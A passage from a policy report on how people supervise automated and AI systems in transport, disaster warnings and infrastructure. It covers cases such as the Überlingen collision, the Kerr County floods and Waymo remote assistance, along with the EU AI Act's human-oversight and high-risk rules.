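California's legislature, by contrast, passed SB 1246 (GovBuddy, *SB 1246*, 2026), which takes effect in July 2028 and requires enough remote staff to respond "immediately" to every call or incident for which a car or a person requests their support. An earlier version required at least one remote worker for every three passenger vehicles, or 277 people for a fleet of 829. The final law lets each company decide how many staff it needs and does not define "immediately". Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During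 Crises* (2025) quoted Missy Cummings of George Mason University on the need to regulate remote assistance, which the law does, though loosely. Cities can sue for penalties if a car obstructs an emergency for more than 30 minutes after officials ask for a technician, but not if remote staff are slow to answer the cars.

Both remedies could work, and a company can adopt both. The evidence for asking less often is limited. Waymo's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday, and if they had done so alone and without error, that record would rule out error rates above about 0.04 percent. But assistants confirmed an unknown share of the crossings, presumably the harder ones, so the record doesn't show how the cars would handle those without help. Hiring more assistants wouldn't help if a wider failure of the phone network cut off the cars, which is quite likely in a major earthquake.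 SB 1246 excuses a company in that case, and only cars that need no confirmation would keep moving.

The state has set firmer rules for how companies respond to emergency crews. Under the regulations announced in California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), companies must answer emergency crews within 30 seconds and direct their cars out of an emergency area within two minutes of an official's message. The DMV, which licenses the cars, also set training and licensing standards for remote staff. California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026) explains that these standards separate remote assistants, who advise a car, from remote drivers, who steer or brake it in real time. A foreign driving licence counts, so an assistant may work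 from another country. SB 1246 will require remote drivers, but not assistants, to be in the United States.

San Francisco asked the Public Utilities Commission to require companies to write emergency plans that grow with their fleets and to test those plans with the city. The commission's next proposal, *Track 1A Decision* (Baker, 2026), dealt with permits, exemptions and airports instead.

Regulators can also intervene across the whole fleet. Until April 2026 the DMV could only suspend or revoke a permit, which it rarely did because the step was so drastic. It can now limit the number of cars, their hours or the roads they use. In November, after recent incidents, the DMV called Waymo's cars an "imminent hazard" and banned them from the state's freeways (Kelety, 2026, *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*).

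### Driverless metros

Metros have dealt with stranded driverless vehicles for much longer. Lille opened a driverless line in 1983, and dozens of cities now have one. At the highest grade of rail automation, no staff need to be on the train. Equipment keeps trains apart, controls their speed, stops them at the platform and opens the doors. On a normal day, the control centre is not involved in any of these tasks.

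Staff there decide what to do when something goes wrong. If a passenger reports smoke, they choose whether to stop the train at once or run it on to the next station, where people can get out easily. If someone is on the track, they decide when to cut the power, and later whether the line is clear enough to restore it. When a sensor fails and the system can no longer locate a train, they may send a colleague to drive it manually at low speed. They also hold trains or turn them back early to even out the gaps between them.

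Much of this role is fixed before the line opens by the safety case, a structured argument, with evidence, that the railway is safe enough to run. Engineers list the hazards and assign each one to equipment, a procedure or a person. Under the European standard EN 50129, the supplier must also state "safety-related application conditions", which the railway's operating company must meet for the argument to hold. For example, detectors might stop all trains when someone falls onto the track, leaving staff to check only that the track is clear before a restart. If the line has no detectors, the safety case may depend on an operator noticing the fall on a camera and cutting the power. The number of screens per operator then becomes a safety condition, and doubling it to save money invalidates the argument, even if the trains run as before.

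Few other sectors write down so precisely what they rely on people to do, yet driverless metros still differ in what they need from staff. Paris put doors along the platform edge on its driverless Line 14, while Nuremberg left its platforms open and installed sensors to detect people on the track. Each city could defend its choice, but the two designs give control centre staff somewhat different jobs.

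A safety case can also allow for too few simultaneous problems. In July 2014, two failures within five days stopped Vancouver's driverless SkyTrain for hours. Passengers forced the doors and walked along the elevated track, so staff had to keep the power off until everyone was clear, which delayed the remaining trains further. Every train was in a safe state by the usual engineering definition, because a stationary train can't hit anything, but the passengers did not treat it as safe.

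Railways are starting to use AI to rearrange timetables after delays. Mussi and colleagues describe two arrangements that main-line railways are exploring. In the first, software detects a disruption, picks new routes or platforms and carries out the plan, while supervisors review its performance and adjust settings such as the size of delay that triggers a change. In the second, dispatchers and software suggest plans to each other and check them together. The signalling system keeps trains apart in both, so a bad plan should cause delays rather than a collision. Railways therefore have more freedom than grid companies to let software carry out its own plans, although on a crowded network one poor local decision can hold up trains far away for hours.

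### AI advice for air traffic controllers

Controllers still give most of the instructions that keep aircraft apart, usually by at least 1,000 feet vertically or five nautical miles horizontally. The planning around this work is often manual too. A control centre divides its airspace into sectors, each with its own controllers, and splits or merges the sectors as traffic changes. Mussi and colleagues report that supervisors make these decisions alone, with the relevant information scattered across several systems. They envisage an AI that would predict when a sector needs splitting, but leave open whether it would recommend the change or make it automatically.

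The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) took comments on its proposal for trustworthy AI until February 2026 and planned a second proposal to adapt the general requirements to particular fields. EUROCONTROL, the intergovernmental organisation that coordinates air traffic across Europe, uses machine learning at its Maastricht control centre to predict the routes aircraft will take and how busy its sectors will be. Errors in these predictions are more likely to cause delays than collisions. The US Federal Aviation Administration's 2024 roadmap recommends starting with low-risk uses and distinguishes models that stay fixed in service from models that keep learning. It also warns engineers against treating AI as if it were a person, because responsibility has to stay with the people who design and use it. The EASA proposal and the US roadmap address how to show that a system deserves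 trust, but neither settles which of a controller's decisions software may take.

Trials have mostly tested advice in simulators. In one, Westin, Borst and Hilburn recorded how 16 professional controllers resolved conflicts between aircraft, then showed them disguised versions of the same traffic with advice that supposedly came from software. The advice was sometimes the controller's own earlier solution and sometimes a colleague's. Controllers accepted their own solutions more often but still rejected some of them. Those rejections could not be a sign of bad software, which is another reason not to judge an AI tool by how often its users override it.

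### Überlingen

Aviation has an agreed rule for another automated system, the traffic alert and collision avoidance system (TCAS), which has issued instructions to pilots since the 1980s. TCAS uses signals from nearby aircraft to estimate how soon each will reach its closest point. It first warns the pilots of traffic, then instructs them to climb or descend if the danger continues. When both aircraft have TCAS, the two units coordinate so that one instructs its crew to climb and the other instructs its crew to descend.

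On the night of 1 July 2002, a Bashkirian Airlines Tupolev carrying 69 people, most of them children, was flying from Moscow to Barcelona. A DHL cargo Boeing with two pilots was flying from Bergamo to Brussels. They were on crossing paths at 36,000 feet near Überlingen, in southern Germany, in airspace that the Swiss company Skyguide controlled from Zurich.

Peter Nielsen was the only controller working in Zurich. He was covering two workstations while a colleague rested, a practice managers had tolerated for years on quiet nights. Technicians had taken the main telephone lines out of service and put the radar into a reduced mode that gave no visual warning of conflicts. The backup telephone line was faulty. Controllers in Karlsruhe saw the two aircraft converging and repeatedly tried and failed to call Zurich. Nielsen was busy with a delayed Airbus approaching Friedrichshafen.

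TCAS warned both crews of traffic 50 seconds before the collision. Seven seconds later Nielsen noticed the conflict and told the Tupolev to descend, and its crew began to do so. After another seven seconds, TCAS instructed the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend. The Boeing's pilots obeyed. In the Tupolev, the co-pilot pointed out that TCAS was indicating a climb, but another pilot answered that the controller was sending them down. Nielsen could not see the TCAS instructions. He repeated his own, then turned back to the Airbus, believing he had solved the problem. The two aircraft descended together and collided at just under 35,000 feet, killing all 71 people on board.

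Nielsen's order would probably have prevented the collision if the Boeing had stayed level, and the TCAS orders would have prevented it if both crews had followed them. The aircraft collided because one crew followed Nielsen and the other followed TCAS, which the rules at the time did not clearly forbid. German investigators found in 2004 that the international rules and the manuals of airlines and manufacturers were incomplete and partly contradictory. The Tupolev's operations manual treated air traffic control as the main protection against collision and TCAS as a backup. The same conflict had occurred seventeen months earlier, when two Japan Airlines aircraft narrowly missed each other after one crew followed a controller and the other followed TCAS. The violent manoeuvres injured about 100 people.

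In November 2003 the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN agency for aviation, made explicit that pilots must follow a TCAS order at once, even when it conflicts with a controller's instruction, unless doing so would endanger the aircraft. They must never manoeuvre in the opposite direction. Once a pilot reports such an order, the controller must not try to change the aircraft's path and is no longer responsible for keeping it apart from other aircraft affected by the manoeuvre.

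Agreement was possible partly because case-by-case judgement makes this problem worse. Each TCAS unit chooses its order on the assumption that the other crew will obey theirs, so a pilot who overrides it for a good reason can still fly into the other aircraft. As with choosing which side of the road to drive on, a common rule matters more than anybody's skill. The short time available was another reason to favour TCAS. An order to climb or descend typically comes 15 to 35 seconds before the closest approach, and a controller needs several of those seconds to speak and hear the reply.

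TCAS also has a very narrow job, advising only on vertical movement. Its logic does not change in service, and engineers can test it against millions of simulated encounters. Aircraft from different makers use equipment built to a common specification, and ICAO could already write procedures for nearly every country. After Überlingen, it also had flight recordings showing, second by second, what happened when two crews followed different authorities. Software that recommends switching actions on a power grid has hardly any of these advantages. Each company's grid is different, and no equivalent of ICAO can write one procedure for them all.

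Even this rule does not fully specify how humans should supervise the system. In most aircraft the pilots fly the manoeuvre by hand, but Airbus has developed an autopilot function that flies it while they watch and can take over. Pilots sometimes respond too weakly or in the wrong direction, and EUROCONTROL has encouraged airlines to check their flight recordings for such cases.

The rule covers only the last half-minute before a collision. Even with it, Nielsen would have had no second controller or working telephone. A man who had lost his wife and two children in the crash killed Nielsen in 2004. Three years later, a Swiss court convicted four Skyguide managers of negligent homicide.

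## Supervision in disaster forecasting and warning

Officials who warn the public about disasters have no single agreed rule like the one pilots follow in the last half-minute before a collision, partly because disasters leave such different amounts of time to act. The table shows the usual arrangements in the United States, starting with the hazard that leaves the least time.

| Hazard | Time for a person to act | What the software works out | Who issues the public alert | Where the authority comes from |
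|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earthquake (West Coast) | Seconds | Location, magnitude, expected shaking, and whether to alert | The US Geological Survey (USGS), automatically | Delegation under the Stafford Act, the main federal disaster law |
| Wildfire (California) | Minutes | Whether a camera picture may show smoke | Usually the county sheriff, as an evacuation order | State law on closing dangerous areas |
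| Flood | Usually hours | Expected rainfall and river levels | The local National Weather Service office; counties can add alerts of their own | Federal law on weather warnings; state and local emergency powers |
| Hurricane | Days | Possible tracks and strengths | The National Hurricane Center; state and local officials order evacuations | The same |

### Earthquakes

ShakeAlert, the USGS warning system, detects the first, weaker waves of an earthquake before the damaging ones arrive. *ShakeAlert Earthquake Early Warning System performance* (2026) describes its three main programs, two of which use seismometers to estimate the earthquake's size and location, while the third uses measurements of how far the ground has moved. If the estimates pass limits that people set in advance, phones in the area sound an alarm without anyone approving the individual alert.

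Damaging earthquake waves travel at roughly 3.5 kilometres a second, so they reach a city 100 kilometres away in about 29 seconds. If detection and delivery take ten seconds, residents have 19 seconds to take cover. If a seismologist also spent 15 seconds checking the readings, residents would have only four seconds, and people within about 85 kilometres, where the shaking is usually worst, would get no warning.

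On 4 December 2025, ShakeAlert sent a warning of a magnitude 5.9 earthquake near Carson City, Nevada, that had not happened. Phones sounded the alert as far away as the San Francisco Bay Area. USGS (2026) traced the mistake to five stations. Three gave false readings because of faulty communications between Reno and the data-processing centres, one had a faulty seismometer, and one picked up local city noise.

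The agreement of five stations was weaker evidence than it appeared because three of them had the same fault. Suppose each station gives a false reading in one minute out of 1,000. If the stations fail independently, four will give false readings together in one minute out of a trillion. If a single communications fault can cause three of those false readings, and it occurs in one minute out of 1,000, four will coincide in one minute out of a million. The software's safeguards, which USGS called "insufficient", had to recognise that kind of failure without a person's help.

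Scientists quickly withdrew the alert, according to Fox 5 DC's *USGS deletes 5.9 quake in Nevada from its website*. Robert de Groot, who leads the ShakeAlert operations team, told KQED that it was the first entirely false alert the system had delivered. Public alerts had begun in California six years earlier. Members of Congress wrote to USGS to ask about the criteria for sending alerts (Rep. Kevin Mullin's office, 2025). USGS is changing how the software recognises false readings, but still requires extremely fast alerts.

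That seems the right choice. A seismologist reviewing alerts might well have stopped this one, but would also have delayed every real one, and most people who get a false alert lose only a few minutes. The scientists' useful role is to withdraw a false alert quickly. ShakeAlert is also automated without being AI in the sense of machine learning, since its main programs apply formulas and templates that seismologists wrote.

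### Wildfires

The University of California San Diego runs ALERTCalifornia, a network of more than 1,000 cameras on mountains and towers. Since 2023, AI software has searched the pictures for smoke and alerted the command centres of Cal Fire, the state fire service. Staff there look at the picture before acting on an alert. Pano AI, a company that sells a similar service, has its own analysts check detections before they reach a fire agency.

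Fog, dust and steam can all resemble smoke, but a person can often tell the difference within a minute by zooming in or turning a second camera towards the spot. If each of 1,000 cameras raised one false alarm a day, staff across the state would get about 42 an hour. Sending a fire engine to each would be impractical, but one person could check them all, at a minute each, with time to spare. A one-minute check also adds little delay when an engine may need 20 minutes to arrive.

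After a fire is confirmed, someone still has to order the people nearby to evacuate, which can take far longer than finding the smoke. The Eaton fire near Los Angeles started at about 6:20 p.m. on 7 January 2025, but western Altadena, where nearly all the deaths occurred, received no evacuation order until about 3:25 the next morning. Better smoke detection could not have helped, because the authorities had known about the fire for nine hours.

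### Hawaii's missile alert

On 13 January 2018, Hawaii's emergency agency mistakenly warned the whole state that a ballistic missile was on its way. It sent the alert through the same phone and broadcast systems that carry flood warnings. A human error during a drill caused the false alert, and no AI was involved.

*Hawaii False Missile Alert* (McGinnis, 2018) sets out the findings of the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates US communications. The recording that started the drill contained both the word "exercise" and the sentence "This is not a drill". One warning officer believed the threat was real and sent the alert. The day supervisor was out of the room because of a misunderstanding at the shift change about which shift would run the drill. Phone companies passed the message on within seconds, and the system did not let them question it.

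The agency let a single officer send a missile alert. McGinnis concluded that requiring a second officer to sign off would have prevented the mistake, because only the first had misunderstood. A 30-second check would use little of the roughly 20 minutes a missile from North Korea would take to reach Hawaii, but the same delay would make most earthquake alerts useless.

Withdrawing the alert was much slower than sending it. The agency took 13 minutes to announce on social media that the alarm was false and 38 to send a correction through the systems that had carried the alert, according to the FCC's *Report and Recommendations on Hawaii Emergency Management Agency*. The drill checklist had no procedure for a correction. Hawaii has since prepared a correction template and now requires two qualified officers to validate every alert and test, as MPR News (2018) reported. A second officer adds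 protection only if they have separate information for judging the threat, because two people who had heard only the same confusing recording could both have got it wrong.

### Floods, and the night of 4 July 2025 in Texas

River and rainfall models estimate what a storm will do, and US forecasters decide whether to issue a warning. According to the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Review of the National Weather Service's Actions to Support Kerr County* (2026), each of 122 local forecast offices issues the flood warnings for its own area. Regional river centres supply forecasts but do not alert the public. The local offices send their alerts through a national system run by the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), which does not review or approve them.

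People also decide in advance which warnings reach phones. The lowest grade of flash flood warning does not trigger a phone alert. The Austin/San Antonio office, whose area floods often, had decided to give all its flash flood warnings a higher grade of expected damage so that every one would trigger an alert. River flood warnings, a separate product, never trigger phone alerts.

The office covers Kerr County, where flooding on the Guadalupe River killed 117 people on 4 July 2025. The timeline below combines the Inspector General's account with local reports.

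| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 1:14 a.m. | Forecasters send a flash flood warning to phones in parts of the county, including Hunt |
| About 3:00 a.m. | The river at Hunt reaches flood stage |
| 3:33 a.m. | Forecasters issue a river flood warning for Kerrville, which does not go to phones |
| From about 3:38 a.m. | Forecasters try to phone the sheriff's office and the county's emergency coordinator |
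| 4:03 a.m. | Still without an answer, they declare a flash flood emergency near Hunt |
| 4:22 a.m. | A firefighter asks a county dispatcher to send a CodeRED alert to Hunt residents |
| 5:01 a.m. | The county sends the CodeRED alert |
| 5:10 a.m. | The gauge at Hunt records 37.5 feet, its last reading |
| 5:34 a.m. | Forecasters send a flash flood warning to phones between Hunt and Kerrville |

CodeRED is a commercial service that counties use to send messages to residents' phones. In radio recordings that CBS News reviewed, the dispatcher told the firefighter to stand by because "we have to get that approved with our supervisor". KSAT (2025) first reported a delay of at least 90 minutes, but the sheriff, Larry Leitha, later gave lawmakers the 5:01 time. Texas Public Radio's *Kerr County officials confirm 40-min lag in response on July 4* (2025) quotes an explanation that the dispatchers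 were "overwhelmed" with calls and radio traffic. The recording proves that the request needed approval, but not that approval took up the 39 minutes. A dispatcher with full authority might still have been too busy to send the alert.

Either way, the county's alerts depended on a person being available. Its two most senior emergency officials testified that they were asleep as the water rose (The Texas Tribune, 2025), and Leitha slept until 4:20, according to KPRC's *Kerr County Sheriff details response timeline for deadly July 4 floods* (2025). An alert at 4:22 would have reached residents 48 minutes before the last reading at Hunt, rather than nine minutes before it. That would still have been too late for some people, since the river was at "major" flood level by about 4 a.m., according to The Texas Tribune's *As the floods hit, Kerrville officials' messages show lack of information* (2025).

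The forecasters had also wanted a person to confirm what was happening. No gauge stands upstream of Hunt on the river's south fork, so they phoned the county for an eyewitness report. When nobody answered, they relied on radar and rain gauges and declared the emergency about 25 minutes after they first tried to call. The county, by contrast, apparently kept waiting when its own check got no reply.

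A county could adopt the forecasters' approach and still keep its supervisor's approval, by letting a dispatcher send the alert if the supervisor has not replied within three minutes. It could also let a river gauge trigger the alarm. Comfort, a town farther down the Guadalupe, has a siren that a gauge can set off automatically or firefighters can sound by hand. The siren sounded that day and nobody died in Comfort, though the town had hours more warning than Hunt.

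Texas has since required sirens in places that the floods struck and that have flooded before. Two bills on training for local emergency coordinators failed, and The Texas Tribune (2026) reports that counties and cities can still hire people with no formal training for the job. The sirens will help only if a person has clear authority to sound them or a gauge is set to trigger them.

AI played no known part in the delay, and a better forecast would have done little about the unanswered telephone. AI might one day give forecasters an earlier estimate of a river's rise. But the World Meteorological Organization (WMO), the UN's weather agency, recognised in *World Meteorological Congress endorses actions to promote AI for forecasts and warnings* (2025) that AI systems still have considerable difficulty with severe local weather and river processes.

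### Hurricanes

When forecasters have days to prepare, they can compare dozens of model runs before publishing. The National Hurricane Center (NHC) began using AI models operationally in late June 2025. In 2026 it added Google DeepMind's model to some of its consensus aids, which combine several models into one forecast. The centre's operations chief, Dan Brown, described the change to the news agency AFP (eNCA, *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots*, 2026). DeepMind's model learns from past weather instead of solving the equations of the atmosphere, and can produce 1,000 scenarios for one storm. Its three-day forecasts are on average as accurate as earlier models' two-day forecasts.

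NHC's specialists treat these results as guidance. Brown said that individual models' projections can "wildly flip" from one run to the next, so specialists judge which models best suit a storm and blend them. They also study live aircraft and satellite data to determine the storm's current structure. The centre issues an official forecast only after this work, which makes this human-in-the-loop supervision. The evacuation order is a further human decision.

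Blending can help even when one model is clearly the best. Take two models with typical errors of 60 and 80 miles along one direction. If their errors are unrelated, the best weighted average has a typical error of

60 × 80 / √(60² + 80²) = 48 miles

which beats either model alone. Wallace Hogsett of NHC makes the same point without the numbers in the National Weather Service's *A Q&A with NHC Science Operation Officer Wallace Hogsett*: AI and physics-based models make different types of errors, and this is valuable to forecasters. But a formula can do the averaging, and some consensus aids already do.

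Whether the specialists still improve on the best model is uncertain. Hogsett says the official forecast is more skilful than any individual model. For storm tracks in 2025, however, DeepMind's model came first and the official forecast second, according to Local 10's *AI weather models changing the hurricane forecast game* (2026). NHC's own review of the season, quoted in the Miami Herald, also found that the model did slightly better at short range. Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026) gives figures from James Franklin, a former NHC branch chief, that show the model ahead of the official track forecast again through 6 September 2026.

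Meszaros (2026) reported in *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts* that conventional models at first predicted that Hurricane Isaias would head towards southeastern Louisiana, while DeepMind's model pointed to the western Florida Panhandle, where the hurricane came ashore in October. A specialist who trusted the conventional models out of long experience would have done worse than DeepMind's model.

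These results justify giving the AI more weight, but they are a weak reason to remove the specialist. Track error measures only where the centre of the storm goes, while a warning also depends on storm surge, rain and how long a coast needs to evacuate. Forecasters avoid large swings in the official track because a county that starts an evacuation, cancels it and starts again may lose the time it needed. This can slightly worsen the average error and still produce better warnings. Franklin, whose figures favour the model, told KION that AI models are "kind of a black box" and harder to use than the older ones. When days are available, having a specialist study the result adds almost no delay.

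### What a false alarm costs

The direct harm from a warning depends on what people have to do in response. Taking cover from an earthquake is quick and mostly harmless, but evacuating a city is slow and can be deadly. About 100 people died in the evacuation of the Houston area before Hurricane Rita in 2005, and the storm then turned away from the city.

A false alarm may also make people ignore the next warning, which affects where an official should set the alarm threshold. Suppose missing a disaster loses the whole benefit of a warning, and the only harm from a false alarm is that it reduces the benefit of the next real warning by 1 percent. By the earlier formula for alarm thresholds, a warning is justified once the probability of disaster exceeds about 1 percent. If the reduction is 10 percent, the threshold rises to about 9 percent. An official who doesn't know the size of this effect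 can't tell which threshold is right.

About three in four US tornado warnings have been false alarms, and studies conflict on whether false alarms put people at greater risk. The economists Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter found in 2009 that tornadoes killed more people in areas with more false alarms. Expected deaths were 12 to 29 percent higher when the false-alarm ratio was one standard deviation higher. Joseph Trainor and colleagues reported in 2015 that people in counties with more false alarms were less likely to take protective action. But JungKyu Rhys Lim, Brooke Fisher Liu and Michael Egnoto surveyed 4,162 people in the southeastern United States and found in 2019 that a county's actual false-alarm ratio did not predict whether people took shelter. Their respondents also believed warnings were more accurate than they were.

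Deaths are a more convincing measure than survey answers, but places with many false alarms may differ in other ways that affect deaths, such as housing. The evidence on hurricanes is more reassuring. Kirstin Dow and Susan Cutter studied coastal residents who had been through two hurricanes in the summer of 1996. The first largely spared them, and the study found that this apparent false alarm had little effect on whether they evacuated for the second.

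There is less evidence about the kinds of alert that failed in Nevada and Hawaii. McGinnis told the Senate that false alerts can shake public trust, which is plausible, but he gave no data. A rare error that is promptly explained may do much less damage than a stream of unnecessary warnings. The Austin/San Antonio office's policy of sending every flash flood warning to phones carries more of this risk, because people can switch such alerts off and would then miss a real emergency. But if an office sent fewer warnings, it might fail to wake people near a rising river.

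### Who may speak for the government

If several organisations publish different warnings, people may not know which to believe. In its 2025 discussions of AI, WMO said that national weather and water services should be the "single official and authoritative voice". Its members then added a section on early warnings to their Technical Regulations. The section requires governments to designate official providers of warnings and define their responsibilities, according to a letter from WMO (2026). A public register lists the providers so that other organisations can check where an alert came from. WMO also says that AI must complement existing forecasting methods, not replace them.

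These provisions settle which institution warns the public, but not whether a person there must approve each warning. One designated service could let software issue routine heat warnings under its name, while another required a forecaster to sign each one, and both would still be official providers. WMO also wanted to avoid unnecessary conflict with national laws, according to its summary of the proposal, so it left governments room to differ.

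The regulations cover weather, water, climate and related environmental hazards, but not earthquakes. Google already uses the motion sensors in Android phones to detect earthquakes and sends automatic alerts in nearly 100 countries, as a supplement to official systems. When a magnitude 7.8 earthquake struck Turkey in February 2023, its software badly underestimated the shaking. Google later acknowledged that it had sent only 469 alerts at its most urgent level, although about ten million people had been close enough to need one.

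## What the law requires

The main law specific to AI is the EU's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024. Its Article 14 requires human oversight of every system the Act classes as high-risk. That category includes only some of the AI used in infrastructure, and the requirement will not apply until December 2027 at the earliest.

### Article 14, clause by clause

The European Commission's *Article 14* page gives the current text in five paragraphs. The first requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. A monthly audit alone would not be enough, and a system with no human in or on the loop seems hard to reconcile with this paragraph.

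The Act does not define "effectively". Gaube and colleagues give the word three meanings. The easiest to meet is that a person can take over when the system fails, and a company could aim for that one. Nobody has settled how to test compliance either. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes methods that range from simple checklists to expensive experiments that measure how well the oversight works. A grid company with a stop button, a manual and training records would pass most checklists, even if its operators caught only 40 percent of the software's errors.

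The second paragraph gives the purpose, which is to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights from both intended use and foreseeable misuse. An operator who accepts every proposal without reading it is arguably misusing the software in a foreseeable way, so the provider should plan for that.

Under the third paragraph, oversight must be "commensurate with the risks, level of autonomy and context of use". The provider can build measures into the system, specify measures for the deployer to carry out, or both. The provider of the switching software, for example, might build in a stop button and specify a second operator during storms. "Commensurate" implies that more risk or more autonomy calls for more oversight, but the Act has no scale for any of the three factors. It therefore doesn't settle how much oversight is required in a cascading grid failure, where the risk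 favours human approval but there is too little time for it.

The fourth paragraph lists what the system must enable its supervisors to do, "as appropriate and proportionate":

1. Understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for anomalies and unexpected performance.
2. Remain aware of automation bias.
3. Interpret the output correctly.
4. Decide not to use the system in a particular situation, or disregard, override or reverse its output.
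5. Intervene, or stop the system so that it halts in a safe state.

An operator who approves every switch can do all five, and so can one who watches the software and steps in when necessary. The two grid companies that supervise the same software differently could therefore both comply. AESIA, the Spanish agency, usually recommends a human in the loop, but its guide is not binding.

Some of the five abilities are hard to apply to infrastructure. No operator can override an action that takes a tenth of a second. The Act does not specify whether the words "as appropriate and proportionate" excuse the provider in such cases or whether high-risk AI cannot be used for them. Halting in a safe state is just as hard to apply to software that balances a grid. The second ability, awareness of automation bias, is easy to provide through a training slide, but being aware of the bias does not mean operators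 can resist it.

Only the fifth paragraph of Article 14 sets a minimum number of people. It applies to remote biometric identification (recognising people at a distance, for example from a street camera). The deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. This rule does not apply to police, border, migration or asylum uses where EU or national law considers it disproportionate. Article 14 sets no minimum for opening a breaker or closing a flood gate.

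### What the deployer must do

According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, a deployer, the organisation that uses the system, must follow the provider's instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Support is easy to overlook, and the controller on duty before the Überlingen collision had very little of it despite having training and authority.

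The deployer may organise its own staff and resources, so it can decide how many machines one operator watches unless the provider's instructions or another law sets a limit.

The deployer must also monitor the system and report serious incidents immediately. If the deployer has reason to think that the system could present a risk even when staff use it as instructed, it must tell the provider and the authorities and suspend use. A grid company could struggle to suspend use during a storm unless it had kept enough trained staff to take over the work.

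Deployers must keep any system logs they control for at least six months. A system that makes ten decisions a day makes about 1,800 in that time, and even if none were wrong, that record would rule out only error rates above about 0.17 percent. A company that deleted its logs after six months would also lose the record of one winter's storms before the next winter began.

### When infrastructure AI is high-risk

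Annex III of the Act lists the uses that make a stand-alone system high-risk. For infrastructure, the list covers safety components in the management and operation of road traffic and critical digital infrastructure, and in the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. In May 2026 the European Commission published its interpretation in *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act with final authority.

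The draft sets two conditions for AI to count as high-risk. The AI must perform a safety function by directly protecting the physical integrity of the infrastructure, which excludes tools that only inform, organise or optimise. The organisation using it must also be a "critical entity", a status that national governments assign under a 2022 directive on resilience. The same software could therefore be high-risk at one grid company but not at another. The vendor may not know whether a customer is a critical entity, because companies need not reveal their status.

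Many systems fall outside this part of the list. The draft excludes oil pipelines, hydrogen production and storage, and the nuclear-specific safety systems of power plants. Annex III does not mention flood barriers, earthquake alerts or weather forecasts, although a separate entry covers AI that ranks emergency calls or dispatches first responders. A relay that only follows an engineer's fixed rule is not an AI system under the Act.

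Aircraft, trains and cars come under the Act's other route to high-risk status, which covers regulated products. Article 14 does not apply to them directly, but EU officials must take its requirements into account when they write rules under each sector's own laws, such as those for aviation.

The draft's examples show where the Commission would draw the line.

| What the AI does | High-risk? | Reason in the draft |
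|---|---|---|
| Adjusts traffic lights as traffic changes | Yes | It directly affects road safety |
| Analyses traffic flow without changing the signals | No | Traffic systems can work without it |
| Translates between a control centre and drivers | Yes | Clear communication makes transport safer |
| Predicts sewage overflows that affect drinking water | Yes | It meets the definition of a safety component |
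| Predicts when a gas pipeline needs maintenance | No | Separate safety systems keep working |
| Finds anomalies in grid data to support decisions on critical functions, such as load distribution | Yes | None beyond that purpose |
| Finds anomalies in grid data for an operator to check | No | It only adds to the information for a decision |
| Warns grid operators of coming outages | No | It is one precaution among several and does not act by itself |
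| Forecasts imbalances on the grid | No | It has no direct link to harm |

The Commission may be right to treat the traffic lights and the outage warning differently. One system changes something in the street while the other sends a message, and bad signal timings can hold up an ambulance even though a backup in the roadside cabinet blocks conflicting greens. But the draft also says to consider whether a backup could prevent the harm, and the Commission credits the grid tool with other safeguards without discussing those at the junction.

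The draft's point that a wrong warning does not create an outage is also incomplete, because it covers only false alarms. If operators have come to rely on the tool, an outage it fails to predict may catch them unprepared.

### Whether human approval changes the classification

In the draft's chapter on Annex III, the European Commission states that human involvement "has no effect on the classification" of a system. Classification depends on the system's intended purpose, which the Commission explains in the chapter on general principles depends on the provider's instructions, technical documents and marketing. A provider cannot make a system low-risk by adding an approval button. The kind of human involvement can matter, but only as evidence that the AI does just a narrow procedural task, prepares for a human assessment, or improves work that a person has already finished.

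The grid examples don't fit this principle well. The draft excludes the outage tool partly because it leaves the action to the control room, and it excludes one anomaly detector because an operator checks its findings. A purpose of informing people wouldn't explain these exclusions, because the sewage predictor and the translation tool also only inform people, and the draft covers both. The draft's list of safety functions includes detecting situations that may lead directly to physical harm and detecting worn parts that need replacing, which seem to cover some outage warnings and some maintenance tools.

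In the running case, the switching software is probably high-risk if it opens breakers by itself to prevent damage. If it only proposes a switch, a company could cite one example to argue that it is high-risk and another to argue that it is not. A company whose software needs an operator's approval might then avoid Article 14, while a competitor whose software acts under an operator's watch would have to comply. The draft would exempt many systems that give recommendations from Article 14, even though the article treats automation bias as a particular concern for such systems.

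The law has also changed since the draft came out. The Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces an amending regulation, usually called the Omnibus, that took effect on 27 July. A component now has a safety function if its intended purpose is to prevent or mitigate risks to health, safety or property. AI used only for purposes such as convenience or optimisation, with no bearing on safety, is not a safety component. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), a law firm's summary, describes the new test as narrower. But another clause also counts any AI whose failure would endanger health and safety as a safety component. An outage-warning tool might qualify under that clause if operators had no other timely warning, but might not if they had several.

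The final guidelines could resolve this. Secure Privacy (2026), a compliance company, reported that the Commission extended its consultation to 23 July and planned to adopt the guidelines by the end of the year. As of early December, it had apparently not adopted them.

### The dates

The Omnibus also postponed the obligations for Annex III systems, including the infrastructure uses, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products by a year, to 2 August 2028. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research note updated in October 2026, gives the delay in preparing technical standards as one reason.

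Systems already in use by the relevant date are exempt unless their design later changes significantly. A private grid company that installs its software in November 2027 and does not significantly change its design may never have to comply. The exemption gives companies a reason to buy early and then avoid large improvements, which is a poor incentive for safety. It is unclear whether retraining a model every month counts as a significant change.

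Providers and deployers of high-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case, so a city cannot keep an old traffic-light system outside the Act forever.

### The United States, Britain and China

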